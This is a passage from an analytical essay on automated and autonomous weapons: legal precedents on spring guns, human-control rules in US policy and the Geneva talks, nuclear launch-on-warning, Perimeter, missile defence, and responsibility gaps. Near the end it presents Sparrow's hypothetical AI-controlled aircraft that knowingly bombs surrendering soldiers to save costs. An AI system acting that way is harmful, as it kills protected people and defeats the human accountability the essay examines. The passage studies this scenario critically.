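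Nobody decided how to treat the aircraft under the fixed rules either, because the gun fired when two sensible limits overlapped. But a staff officer could have found that overlap with a sheet of graph paper, and a classifier's mistakes are much harder to find. The person who puts a classifier into service does decide to accept some risk, but it is less plausible that he already decided what the gun would fire at.

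### Spring guns and retaliation devices

Courts have long dealt with people who leave a weapon to fire in their absence. In the English case *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), the defendant set up a spring gun, triggered by a wire, after a theft from the walled garden where he grew valuable tulips. He put up no warning because he wanted to catch the thief. A young man climbed the wall in daylight to fetch a neighbour's peahen, and the gun shot him in the knee. The court held the owner liable. In *Katko v Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple wired a shotgun to a bedroom door in an empty farmhouse after several break-ins. It badly wounded the leg of a man who had come to steal old bottles and jars. The state's supreme court still upheld damages of $30,000, because the owners had no right to do with a device what they could not lawfully do in person.

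Both courts treated the person who set the gun much as if he had been there and pulled the trigger himself. His earlier decision to set it made him answerable for the injury. If we applied the same test to the strait, we would ask whether the captain could rightly have fired at the aircraft himself. Perhaps he could have, if he had been at the console with the same figures, because a reasonable mistake about an attack often excuses a person who fires in self-defence.

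The law should arguably be stricter when a device does the shooting. In *People v Ceballos* (1974), a man had rigged a pistol in his garage, and it shot a sixteen-year-old burglar in the face. The California Supreme Court pointed out that an owner who is present may realise he does not need to shoot, whereas such devices are "without mercy or discretion" and endanger children and firemen as well as burglars. A person who sets a device gives up the chance to notice his own mistake. The captain gave up part of that chance, so he could arguably plead mistake less easily than a sailor who had studied the contact and misjudged it.

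The comparison has limits. The owners were protecting tulips and an empty house, while the captain was protecting his crew's lives, and he was still aboard and could switch the gun off. In wartime, the law of war would apply to him rather than the law of trespass. A warning might also matter. In 1820 an English court had refused damages to a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in the wood, and navies similarly warn aircraft to keep away from their ships. But a pilot who has lost electrical power may not hear the warning.

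Philosophers have asked a related question about retaliation, which is whether permission to switch on a device that will retaliate automatically also makes the harm it later does permissible. Larry Alexander's *The Doomsday Machine* (1980) defends an answer close to yes. It argues that people may protect their property with dangers that an intruder knows about, and that an intruder who goes ahead anyway has little to complain about, even if the injury is much worse than the theft deserved. In *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985), Warren Quinn imagined machines that would detect crimes, identify the criminals and punish them without further human decision. He argued that people may set up such threats to protect themselves, and that the right to punish comes from this right to threaten.

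An obvious objection is that the reason for a threat may no longer apply once the threat has failed. A shopkeeper can have good reason to threaten thieves with prison, but if somebody steals anyway, locking him up needs a justification other than deterring him from that theft. This matters a good deal for nuclear retaliation, which may come too late to protect anybody.

A ship's gun does not have this problem when it fires at a missile, because destroying the missile protects the crew directly. Alexander's and Quinn's arguments both depend on the person harmed being a wrongdoer who had fair warning and could have avoided the harm by behaving properly. The passengers had done nothing wrong, so even if an attacker would have no complaint against the captain, the captain needs a separate justification for putting everyone else at risk. He has one only if he weighed that risk or reasonably relied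 on somebody who had.

### Advance control directives

One response to these difficulties is to make the earlier decision more carefully. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that armed forces write an "advance control directive" before they use an autonomous system. The idea comes from medicine, where a patient can use an advance care directive to record what doctors should do if she can no longer decide for herself. Devitt observes that training can speed up simple, practised judgments, but not careful deliberation. People with the authority to decide should therefore deliberate beforehand, in consultation with experts and without time pressure, and set out what the system may do in an explicit contract. Investigators could compare the system's behaviour with the contract after an accident.

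The decision-makers would first work with the system in development, exercises and trials. For a very fast system, engineers would slow down the simulation until people could follow each decision and the probabilities behind it. For a very slow one, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, they would speed up the simulation, since people lose concentration when nothing happens. If the captain's officers had replayed the last ten seconds of a simulated engagement at a thirtieth of normal speed, they would have had five minutes to discuss what else could produce those figures, and somebody might have thought of a small aircraft with an electrical fault.

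The medical comparison works less well for consent. A patient who refuses resuscitation is deciding about her own life, whereas the captain's directive endangers strangers who have not agreed to it. Patients also find it hard to foresee their illnesses, so many name a relative to decide whatever the document leaves out. An officer at the console could play that role for slow contacts, but nobody could decide in time for fast ones.

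Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for her scheme, and she accepts that a contract may not fully explain unexpected emergent behaviour. But the gun in the strait was quite predictable, and writing a directive for it would have given somebody a reason to examine its speed and height limits together.

### Missiles rather than people

A missile has no crew, so destroying one kills nobody, although falling debris might. A person who thinks machines should never choose which people to kill can therefore consistently accept automatic fire at missiles. The captain also does not have to make the judgements that firing at people requires, such as whether they are civilians, wounded or trying to surrender.

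But this reason concerns only the intended target, so it does not help when the gun hits something else, as it did in the strait. It also fails when the gun fires at an enemy bomber as intended, because the bomber has a crew. The captain may lawfully kill the crew in wartime, but the gun can no longer be excused by saying that it does not attack people.

How well a defence avoids hitting people depends on what its sensors can rule out. A mortar bomb in flight has no engine, so its path depends almost entirely on gravity and air resistance. A computer can check whether a radar track fits such a path, which no pilot follows for long. Speed can also distinguish some weapons from aircraft. An airliner cruises at about 250 m/s, so a gun that fires only at objects faster than 900 m/s will never fire at an airliner whose speed it has measured correctly, and very few crewed aircraft fly fast enough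 for it to fire at them. A missile that skims the waves at 300 m/s is much harder to distinguish from an aircraft, because a fighter can fly at the same speed and height. Defences against shells and very fast missiles therefore have a better claim to special treatment than a gun with a minimum target speed of 100 m/s.

### No time for a person to react

The best reason for firing automatically at fast missiles is the shortage of time, which affects defence much more often than attack. A navy planning to bomb an airfield can usually choose its moment and wait if it is unsure about the target, but during an attack on a ship, the attacker determines how much time the ship has to respond.

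The shortage of time that can justify automatic fire at missiles does not justify it at slow contacts such as the aircraft in the strait. Even with missiles, the shortage depends partly on earlier choices. A radar aircraft overhead could have detected a low missile from farther away, and the navy could perhaps have sent the ship by another route. Without those options, the captain may still have been right to use automatic mode, but his superiors should have to explain why he had so few seconds.

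A lack of time also does not show that the gun will choose its targets well. If nobody can check a contact before the gun fires, its targeting criteria have to be good enough without a check, and a navy does not know whether they are if it has never tested them against local air traffic.

The argument from speed can extend beyond defence. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the new version warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress with AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine covers how US forces choose targets in attack as well as defence. If each side automates because the other might, both will have less time to decide, and each will have a stronger argument for automating further. A Pentagon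 official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The three reasons are much more persuasive together than separately. A captain has a good case for automatic fire if he switches the gun on for a short passage and it fires only at objects too fast to have people on board and too fast for his crew to assess. In the strait, he could say only that he had approved the rule, and soldiers who lay mines can say the same.

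### How the Pentagon draws the line

US policy bases its exception for automated defences mainly on the type of target and the shortage of time, and it also requires a human supervisor. The exception in the Department of Defense's 2012 directive covered only the "local defense" of crewed bases and vehicles.

The 2023 version exempts systems of this type from a special review. Other new autonomous weapons generally need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and from a similar group before use in the field. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that operator-supervised weapons can avoid this review if they defend against "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than personnel. The 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons that protect unmanned vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare,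 told the publication that the change makes it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

The extension is harder to justify than the original exemption because an unmanned boat, unlike a warship, has no sailors aboard who would die if a missile got through. The boat may still be worth defending automatically, especially if it carries a radar that a crewed ship relies on. But a navy should accept much less risk to strangers to save a boat than to save 200 sailors.

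Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic testing, which might have exposed the gun's problem with light aircraft. But the Department of Defense leaves some weapons out of the directive altogether, such as cyber weapons, unguided munitions and mines. Other rules therefore have to deal with mines, the weapons most like spring guns. The White House's 2026 order to revise the directive could change some of this. Just Security described the update as pending and argued that it should tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons.

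### The talks in Geneva

States have argued about a similar distinction under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) worked on a description of lethal autonomous weapons and a set of possible rules for them. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, defines such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this definition if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, though states could later agree to exclude certain types of system.

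In the final week, delegates were still debating how much a person has to decide beforehand. Bangladesh's delegate said that people should determine the specific targets, not only define a category of them. The chair then put an interpretation on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Under this interpretation, a weapon may fall outside the description if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. It remains inside if they have chosen only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to engage. The chair added that the description depends on what a weapon is capable of doing, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on what it was designed to do.

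A ship's gun in automatic mode therefore seems to be a lethal autonomous weapon, even though the captain approved its criteria and the navy bought it only for defence. *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, also counts air-defence and anti-missile systems among these weapons. Many drones in the war in Ukraine can steer themselves for the last 500 m, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). If the pilot has already picked out one vehicle, such a drone would probably fall outside the description. The description would then cover a gun that protects a crew and leave out a drone that attacks one, because it concerns who picks the target. A weapon that meets the description is not automatically illegal.

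Under the December draft, a navy could keep using such a gun, but states should limit the types of target, the number of engagements, and how long and where the weapon operates. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. It should not be able to change its own mission parameters significantly without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission. Delegates changed the text before adopting it. Turkey's delegate stated for the record that one paragraph of the revised text did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a human had already authorised, "including for self-protection". This comes close to an exception for defences, but it is one state's interpretation.

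The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair said at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. At the preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had insisted on major changes at the last minute, and Russia's delegate said each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

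The review conference met in November 2026 and did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether that instrument should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but the conference needed everyone's agreement, and Mother Jones reports that the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed.

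The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. Its official Cordula Droege explained in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* that it does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as a missile or a warship, but not a bridge that an army is using.

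A defence that fires only at missiles would easily comply with both proposals. The gun in the strait is a less clear case. A passenger aircraft is not a military objective, but the navy had neither designed nor used the gun to target people directly. The ICRC also wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. That prohibition might have helped the passengers more, if it had forced the navy to find out how the gun would respond to ordinary air traffic.

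### Have air defences lowered the standard of control?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international relations, think the way states use air defences has already done some harm. Their 2021 report *Meaning-less Human Control* examines how armed forces have automated these systems over several decades. As computers took over more of the work, operators increasingly had to watch the system and intervene if it made a mistake, often without enough time or a good enough understanding of how it worked. States did not openly agree that this was enough human control, but Bode and Watts argue that by buying and using the systems, they gradually made a very limited human role seem acceptable.

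Defenders of these systems can reply that the systems save crews' lives. An operator who studies every contact may let a missile through, and the attack on the USS Stark shows how much damage a missile can do. This strongly supports having such guns and using automatic mode in a missile attack. But it does not answer Bode and Watts, because a practice can save lives and still lead people to expect too little of human operators. Evidence that the lower standard has stayed confined to missile defence would be a better answer.

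The evidence on that point is mixed. The Pentagon generally requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons that search for targets, which suggests it does not regard a ship's gun as the model for every weapon. But it has extended the exemption for local defence to unmanned vehicles, and its 2026 doctrine cites speed as a reason for autonomy in targeting generally. It is also hard to say how much air defence contributed to the automation of other weapons. Computers became cheaper and better for every purpose, so armies might have automated those weapons even if nobody had built the Phalanx.

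Bode and Watts's criticism of the operator's role seems right in the case of the strait. A navy that counts the hesitating sailor as sufficient human control has less reason to pay for a review of the engagement criteria.

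## Could nuclear defence or retaliation be left to a computer?

Periodic review, the form of control that Kuflik refused to give up, depends on learning from mistakes. If the gun in the strait shoots down a passenger aircraft, the navy can switch off every gun of that type and find out what went wrong. A government that launches nuclear ballistic missiles because of a false alarm cannot recall them in flight. It will probably have no chance to investigate the mistake either, because the country it attacked will fire back and might kill the people who would carry out the review.

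### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. It appeals to governments that keep missiles in silos, because an enemy knows where the silos are and could destroy them. Missiles on submarines at sea are much harder to find, so a government that relies on them can wait until it is certain of an attack.

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose satellites need two minutes to detect the hot exhaust, warning crews spend four minutes checking the report, and officials take six to reach the president and explain the options. If it then takes eight minutes to send the order and get the missiles clear of their silos, the president has ten minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 12 minutes, less than the 20 needed for the other steps.

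The United States built early-warning radars in the 1980s partly to make a launch under attack possible. According to CSIS, it now also uses them to track targets for missile defences. A fault in one radar could therefore mislead both the people considering retaliation and those defending the country at the same time.

Ten minutes is very little time for a decision that could kill millions of people, but it is far longer than the sailor in the strait had. It leaves time for a president to ask whether a second type of sensor has detected anything, and for a warning officer to telephone a radar station. The shortage of time is a good reason to rehearse the procedure or move missiles from silos to submarines, but a poor reason to give the decision to a computer. A computer could respond before the 12-minute missile landed only by acting on the first reports, before anybody had checked them.

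### Petrov's five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov could not launch anything himself, but his job was to tell his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide what to do.

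He told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles when they had over a thousand, and he did not fully trust the new system. The ground radars showed nothing. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile exhaust.

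A programmer could have turned some of Petrov's reasoning into rules. One rule might be to ignore any attack of fewer than 20 missiles, although an enemy who found out about it could send 19. But that rule would not have screened out the false alarm of 9 November 1979, when training exercise data showing a full-scale Soviet attack appeared on the live screens of the North American air defence command. The crews there checked the sensors directly and found no missiles.

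A better rule would require satellites and radars to agree, which would have stopped both alarms. But a programmer has to choose the checks before knowing what will go wrong. Petrov could ask whether the whole report made sense, including whether the machine that produced it was working.

The incident is weaker evidence for relying on people in general. Petrov believed that some of his colleagues would have reported an attack, and they might have been as conscientious as he was. His superiors might also have doubted the report. The case does show that a person who is free to disbelieve a computer can stop a false alarm that its designers did not anticipate.

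### Eisenhower's advance authority

Long before Petrov's alarm, the United States had tried to save time by authorising officers in advance to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive, a research group that gets secret government documents released, reports that in the mid-1950s President Eisenhower approved instructions for using them to defend US territory against air attack. He soon supported broader instructions that would let certain commanders respond quickly to other kinds of attack.

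Nuclear weapons had a practical use in air defence, since a fighter could fire an unguided rocket into a formation of bombers and rely on the size of the explosion to destroy them. The air force's Genie rocket, which entered service in 1957, had about a tenth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. War plans called for widespread use of thousands of air-defence weapons against Soviet bombers, according to documents published with the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

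*Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, a February 1957 document reproduced in The President and the Bomb, starts from the existing policy that the president would decide what authority to give in advance. Eisenhower issued the authorisation that May. William Burr, who directs the Archive's nuclear documentation project, explains that it supplied the guidelines for more detailed instructions. Eisenhower approved one version of those instructions in early 1959, subject to revision, and another late that year.

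The main condition for retaliation was that nobody could reach the president. According to the National Security Archive, the commanders who would then have authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. A 1959 memo quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* limits the authority to cases where the "urgency of time and circumstances" clearly rules out a decision by the president or whoever is acting for him.

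Nuclear air defence is the closest of these arrangements to the captain's gun. It was defensive, and a superior had decided in advance when his forces could fire. But Eisenhower predelegated authority to officers, who could decline to fire. An officer who thought the supposed bombers might be airliners could send a pilot to look.

The officers were also dangerous, because Eisenhower could not know how each of them would judge an emergency, and one who wrongly believed that Washington had been destroyed could have started a war. A computer would have applied the conditions more consistently. But someone would have had to define "urgency of time and circumstances" precisely enough to program, and a bad definition would have produced the same mistake at every base.

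### Did a person remain in Perimeter?

The Soviet Union built a more automated system, called Perimeter and nicknamed the Dead Hand, so that it could still retaliate with its missiles if a surprise attack killed the country's leaders. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, helped perfect it. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls it "partially automatic" and says it went on combat duty in 1985.

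Much of the public account comes from Yarynich and other Soviet veterans, so some details are uncertain. Apparently a senior official would first activate the system during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, if the system detected an attack, it would check its communication links to the General Staff's war room. If the links still worked and there were no further signs of attack for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it would shut down, on the assumption that somebody was alive to give the order. If the links had failed, it would transfer the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

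That person would decide whether to press the button. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 account in Wired magazine, also describes a single man in a hidden bunker. If these accounts are right, Perimeter determined who had the authority to give the final order, but did not give the order itself. Eisenhower had named his commanders and set the conditions himself, and an officer would have judged whether the conditions applied. Perimeter's computer would have made that judgment and passed over every surviving general who had lost contact.

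It is hard to say how much of a check the officer in the bunker would have been. He might be 25 years old, alone or nearly alone, and unable to telephone anyone. He would just have learned from the machine that his government was dead. Petrov had superiors to talk to and radars to compare with the satellites, and he knew that the world outside was still there. The officer could have refused, but with much less to base that decision on.

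Perimeter may nevertheless have made nuclear war less likely. Yarynich and another former insider told Wired, in a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, that its purpose was to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A general who sees five missiles on a screen may want to launch immediately for fear of losing the chance. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he is wrong to wait and is killed, he can wait. This explanation is plausible partly because the Soviet government kept the system secret, and a secret device cannot deter an enemy. But it comes from people who had worked on the system or defended it, and they had some reason to present it favourably.

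### Shooting down missiles as they rise

In March 1983, six months before Petrov's alarm, President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023) reprints the speech. The Strategic Defense Initiative that followed was meant to attack missiles at several stages of flight. The boost phase, when the engines are still burning, was the most attractive because the exhaust is easy to see and destroying a missile before its warheads separate destroys them all.

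The boost phase lasts only a few minutes. Suppose that a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds, that satellites take 45 seconds to detect and track it, and that the nearest interceptor is 500 km away and flies at 6 km/s. The interceptor needs about 83 seconds to get there, which leaves 52 seconds for a decision. An officer already at a console could approve a defence against the whole attack in that time, but could not consider several hundred missiles one by one. If the enemy builds missiles that burn out in two minutes, the interceptor will arrive too late even if it launches without human approval.

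Firing an interceptor by mistake is far less dangerous than launching a nuclear missile by mistake. If the alarm came from sunlight on clouds, the interceptor would hit nothing and burn up in the atmosphere. But an interceptor could also hit a rocket carrying astronauts, or a Russian test missile, and the Russian government might conclude that an attack on its forces had begun. A mistake would have been more dangerous with one weapon that scientists studied for the initiative, a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, because firing it meant setting off a nuclear bomb in space.

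David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in 1985 from a panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He argued that nobody could ever trust the software, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before it had to work. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* replied that critics wrongly imagined one huge program in one command centre. It said that many small computers, on satellites and on the ground, could share the work, so one failure would be less likely to cripple the rest.

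This is a good answer to the fear that the defence would crash during an attack. It does not help with false alarms, because a thousand separate computers with the same bad criteria will all make the same mistake. Spreading the decision among satellites also makes it harder to put a person anywhere in the process. The Department of Defense's *1990 Report to Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990) counted Brilliant Pebbles among the programme's biggest breakthroughs. These were small interceptors designed to orbit separately, each with its own sensors and computer.

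The United States spent about $30 billion on the initiative in its first ten years and never put such interceptors into service.

### The "affirmative human decision" law

The U.S. Congress had already passed the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) by the time Brilliant Pebbles appeared. Section 224 covers command and control systems for defence against ballistic missiles in the boost phase or the post-boost phase, when the warheads separate. No federal agency may plan for, fund or otherwise support the development of such a system if it would allow the defences to "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire except by affirmative human decision at ...".

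The provision appears to be still in force. The notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* include it, although they record the repeal of many neighbouring missile-defence provisions in December 2024. An official government compilation from February 2025 also prints section 224 in full, while marking section 222 of the same act as repealed. Congress could have repealed section 224 since then.

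Its meaning is less certain than its status. "Affirmative" seems to rule out consent by silence, so a sailor's failure to press a stop button would not satisfy it. But Congress did not specify that a person must approve each shot. An officer might be able to authorise a defence against everything launched from a particular region in the next ten minutes, much as the captain authorised his gun for the passage. It is harder to argue that a peacetime decision to leave the defence on automatic for a year is a decision to fire. The phrase "appropriate level of authority" also leaves open whether a colonel could make the decision or only a general.

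The law does not cover the middle of a missile's flight, when warheads coast through space for perhaps 20 minutes. This omission matters little, because people have the most time to decide then.

### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump revived the idea of a national shield in an executive order of January 2025. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is supposed to protect the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any enemy. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* argues that technology has made a comprehensive shield more achievable than it was in the 1980s. But better rockets and sensors do not lengthen the boost phase, so the new programme still faces the problem of when a person decides.

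The most ambitious part of Golden Dome would put interceptors in low orbit. Scoles (2026) reports in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that the full system might need thousands, because satellites move constantly and only a few would be near a given launch at any moment. Twelve companies are building prototypes. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in August 2026 that the Pentagon would decide on production only after the prototypes had passed four tests (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*, 2026). The first large tests of the wider shield concentrated on command software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026).

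Officials have described the human role in somewhat different ways. In April 2026 Guetlein promised a shield that would be "layered, integrated, and automated" (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). A general at the North American air defence command wanted to move away from separate systems that depend on decisions at human speed, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. In September Guetlein said the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates.

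Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, compare this to a slider and ask who moves it. They support Golden Dome and think that no human chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in time. But they want someone to decide in advance who may declare that the threat has accelerated, which targets the system may then engage by itself, and what it should do about a contact that could be a missile or debris. An enemy might also learn what moves the slider and use that to provoke the system.

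They cite Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds because officials wrote and rehearsed the rules in advance. The comparison supports rehearsal, but a false siren only sends people to a shelter unnecessarily. Another of their examples suggests that speed is not always enough. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan after arriving at about the same time as a friendly drone. The defenders needed to tell the two drones apart, and a faster launcher would not have helped them do that.

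Section 224 bears directly on the slider because it concerns what a system would permit, rather than how officers usually operate it. If the automatic end of the slider let interceptors attack rising missiles without any human decision, developing the system would seem to be illegal, even if officers kept the slider at the other end in peacetime. The Pentagon could answer that moving the slider is the affirmative decision. That reading is reasonable if a commander moves it because an attack has started, but not if a computer moves it or it moves by default when tension rises.

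A newer provision supports the same conclusion. Section 5516 of the U.S. Code's *Chapter 551* makes targeting, launch authorisation and engagement in missile defence an "inherently governmental function" that only federal officers, employees or members of the armed forces may perform. Congress wrote it to stop companies from selling interception as a subscription service. Read literally, it excludes computers as well as contractors, though a court might hold that an officer who uses a computer is still performing the function.

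Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, but it would exempt time-critical defensive systems. Interceptors in orbit would probably be exempt, even though the 52 seconds in the earlier example are more than enough to comply with a five-second rule.

Golden Dome may not need much automation for the next few years. Guetlein said in September 2026 that the first stage, due by 2028, would protect against an attack by a "rogue nation" or one meant to coerce the country by killing its leaders. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that this stage could be mostly the existing interceptors in Alaska, with some additions. Those interceptors hit warheads in space, many minutes after launch, so officers have time to approve an engagement. The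 pressure to remove officers from that decision will be greatest in the full version, planned for 2035.

### Promises to keep humans in control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short, had no means of verification and did not bind Russia, but it was still valuable for two nuclear rivals to agree on the principle in public.

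The US defence authorisation act that became law the following month declared, as a statement of policy, that the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its version of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the bill would ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch and require rules on testing and human oversight before the Pentagon develops or fields autonomous weapons. The ban would take effect only if Congress enacted it.

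All these commitments concern the decision to launch, and they would not have helped much in 1983. If Petrov had passed on the computer's report as genuine, the Soviet leaders would still have made the decision themselves, as the Biden and Xi statement requires, but they would have based it on a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds. Perimeter would also comply, since a person presses the button. A promise about warning systems would be more useful, for example that no government will rely on a report of an attack until people have checked it against a second type of sensor. *Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations*, the US military instruction analysed by Hayes (2026), covers the detection of nuclear explosions as well as missiles, so American crews already have more than one kind of evidence to compare.

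### Would automatic retaliation deter better?

The argument for an automatic device is that threats work better when nobody doubts them. An enemy might hope to kill the president before he can respond, or expect him to hold back because retaliation can't save the cities already lost. With an automatic device, the enemy can't count on either. Alexander and Quinn ask whether such a device is fair to the people it threatens, but a government also has to ask how often it will go off by mistake.

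Suppose that a warning system gives a serious false alarm once in ten years, which is less often than the American and Soviet systems did around 1980, and that the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year. On average, 1,000 years would bring 100 false alarms and one real attack, so any one alarm is about 99% likely to be false. A fully automatic device would retaliate after every alarm. An officer who stops nine out of ten false alarms would cut the number of mistaken launches from 100 to 10.

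The officer might also fail to retaliate against a real attack. Even if that happened one time in ten, an enemy would still face a 90% chance of destruction, and it is hard to imagine a government that would attack at those odds but not if destruction were nearly certain. But suppose, generously, that automatic retaliation prevented every real attack. It would prevent one war in 1,000 years and cause 90 that the officer would have stopped. For the computer and the officer to lead to the same number of wars, false alarms would have to be about 900 years apart. Engineers would need roughly 2,700 years of testing without a false alarm to be reasonably sure of that, by the statistical rule that applied to the classifier.

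These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks a real attack is ten times more likely could accept one false alarm every 90 years. Testing would then take 270 years, which is still far too long.

A supporter of automatic retaliation could propose a device like Perimeter, which waits for nuclear explosions on the ground and which officials activate only in a crisis. Such a device would give far fewer false alarms than one that reacts to satellite warnings. If it failed once per ten years of operation but was active for only ten days in every ten years, it would go wrong about once in 3,650 years. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since a crisis is when an accident at a nuclear base, or a conventional attack on a telephone exchange, might be mistaken for the destruction of the government.

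But a device that waits for explosions does not need to be automatic, because it does not have to launch missiles before the warheads land. Perimeter reportedly allowed as much as an hour before it shut down, and an officer can use that time to look for any sign that the government has survived. By most accounts, the Soviet designers still put a person in the bunker, although they had the best case anyone has made for a machine that retaliates by itself.

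## Is anyone to blame when an automated defence kills the wrong people?

If Perimeter had ever launched by mistake, few people would have survived to decide who was to blame. After the deaths in the strait, the families can question the captain, the staff ashore and the manufacturer, but they may still find that nobody deserves blame. Some philosophers expect this to happen so often with autonomous weapons that they think it is wrong to use them.

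### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applies the usual conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, to machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, so the manufacturer passes control to the operator along with it. Even a candle has a sort of unwritten manual. If a woman burns down her house with a candle, she is responsible, but since nobody expects a candle to explode, the manufacturer is responsible if it does.

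Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole through no one's fault, and society bears the cost.

He then gives the vehicle a program that photographs the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose a route. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on what it had recorded on Mars. Matthias also gives more familiar examples, including a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. A program that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some errors, so its makers cannot remove them all beforehand. He concludes that it would be unjust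 to hold the maker or the operator responsible. Since he also thinks people will not give up such machines, he argues that there is a responsibility gap.

This argument does not cover the gun in the strait. Matthias thinks that when a person has written every line of a program, any error is the programmer's, and the programmer can rightly be held responsible for it. If the machine works as specified, the operator is responsible, and in the strait that would be the captain. But if the captain's manual left out light aircraft, at least part of the responsibility stays with whoever should have told him about them.

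It is also unclear why the second accident on Mars reveals a gap when the first was only bad luck, since nobody had enough control in either. Matthias seems to answer that learning machines will make such cases common. That is a good reason to arrange insurance, but he needs a further argument to show that somebody ought to be responsible, and Sparrow supplies one for the case of war.

### Sparrow's argument against killer robots

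Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not made a mistake. It knows that the soldiers want to surrender, and it kills them because guarding prisoners would cost too much, or perhaps to frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument against using such a weapon has four premises:

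1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the people it kills.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. The commander who sends it into battle is not responsible either.
4. Nor is the weapon itself.

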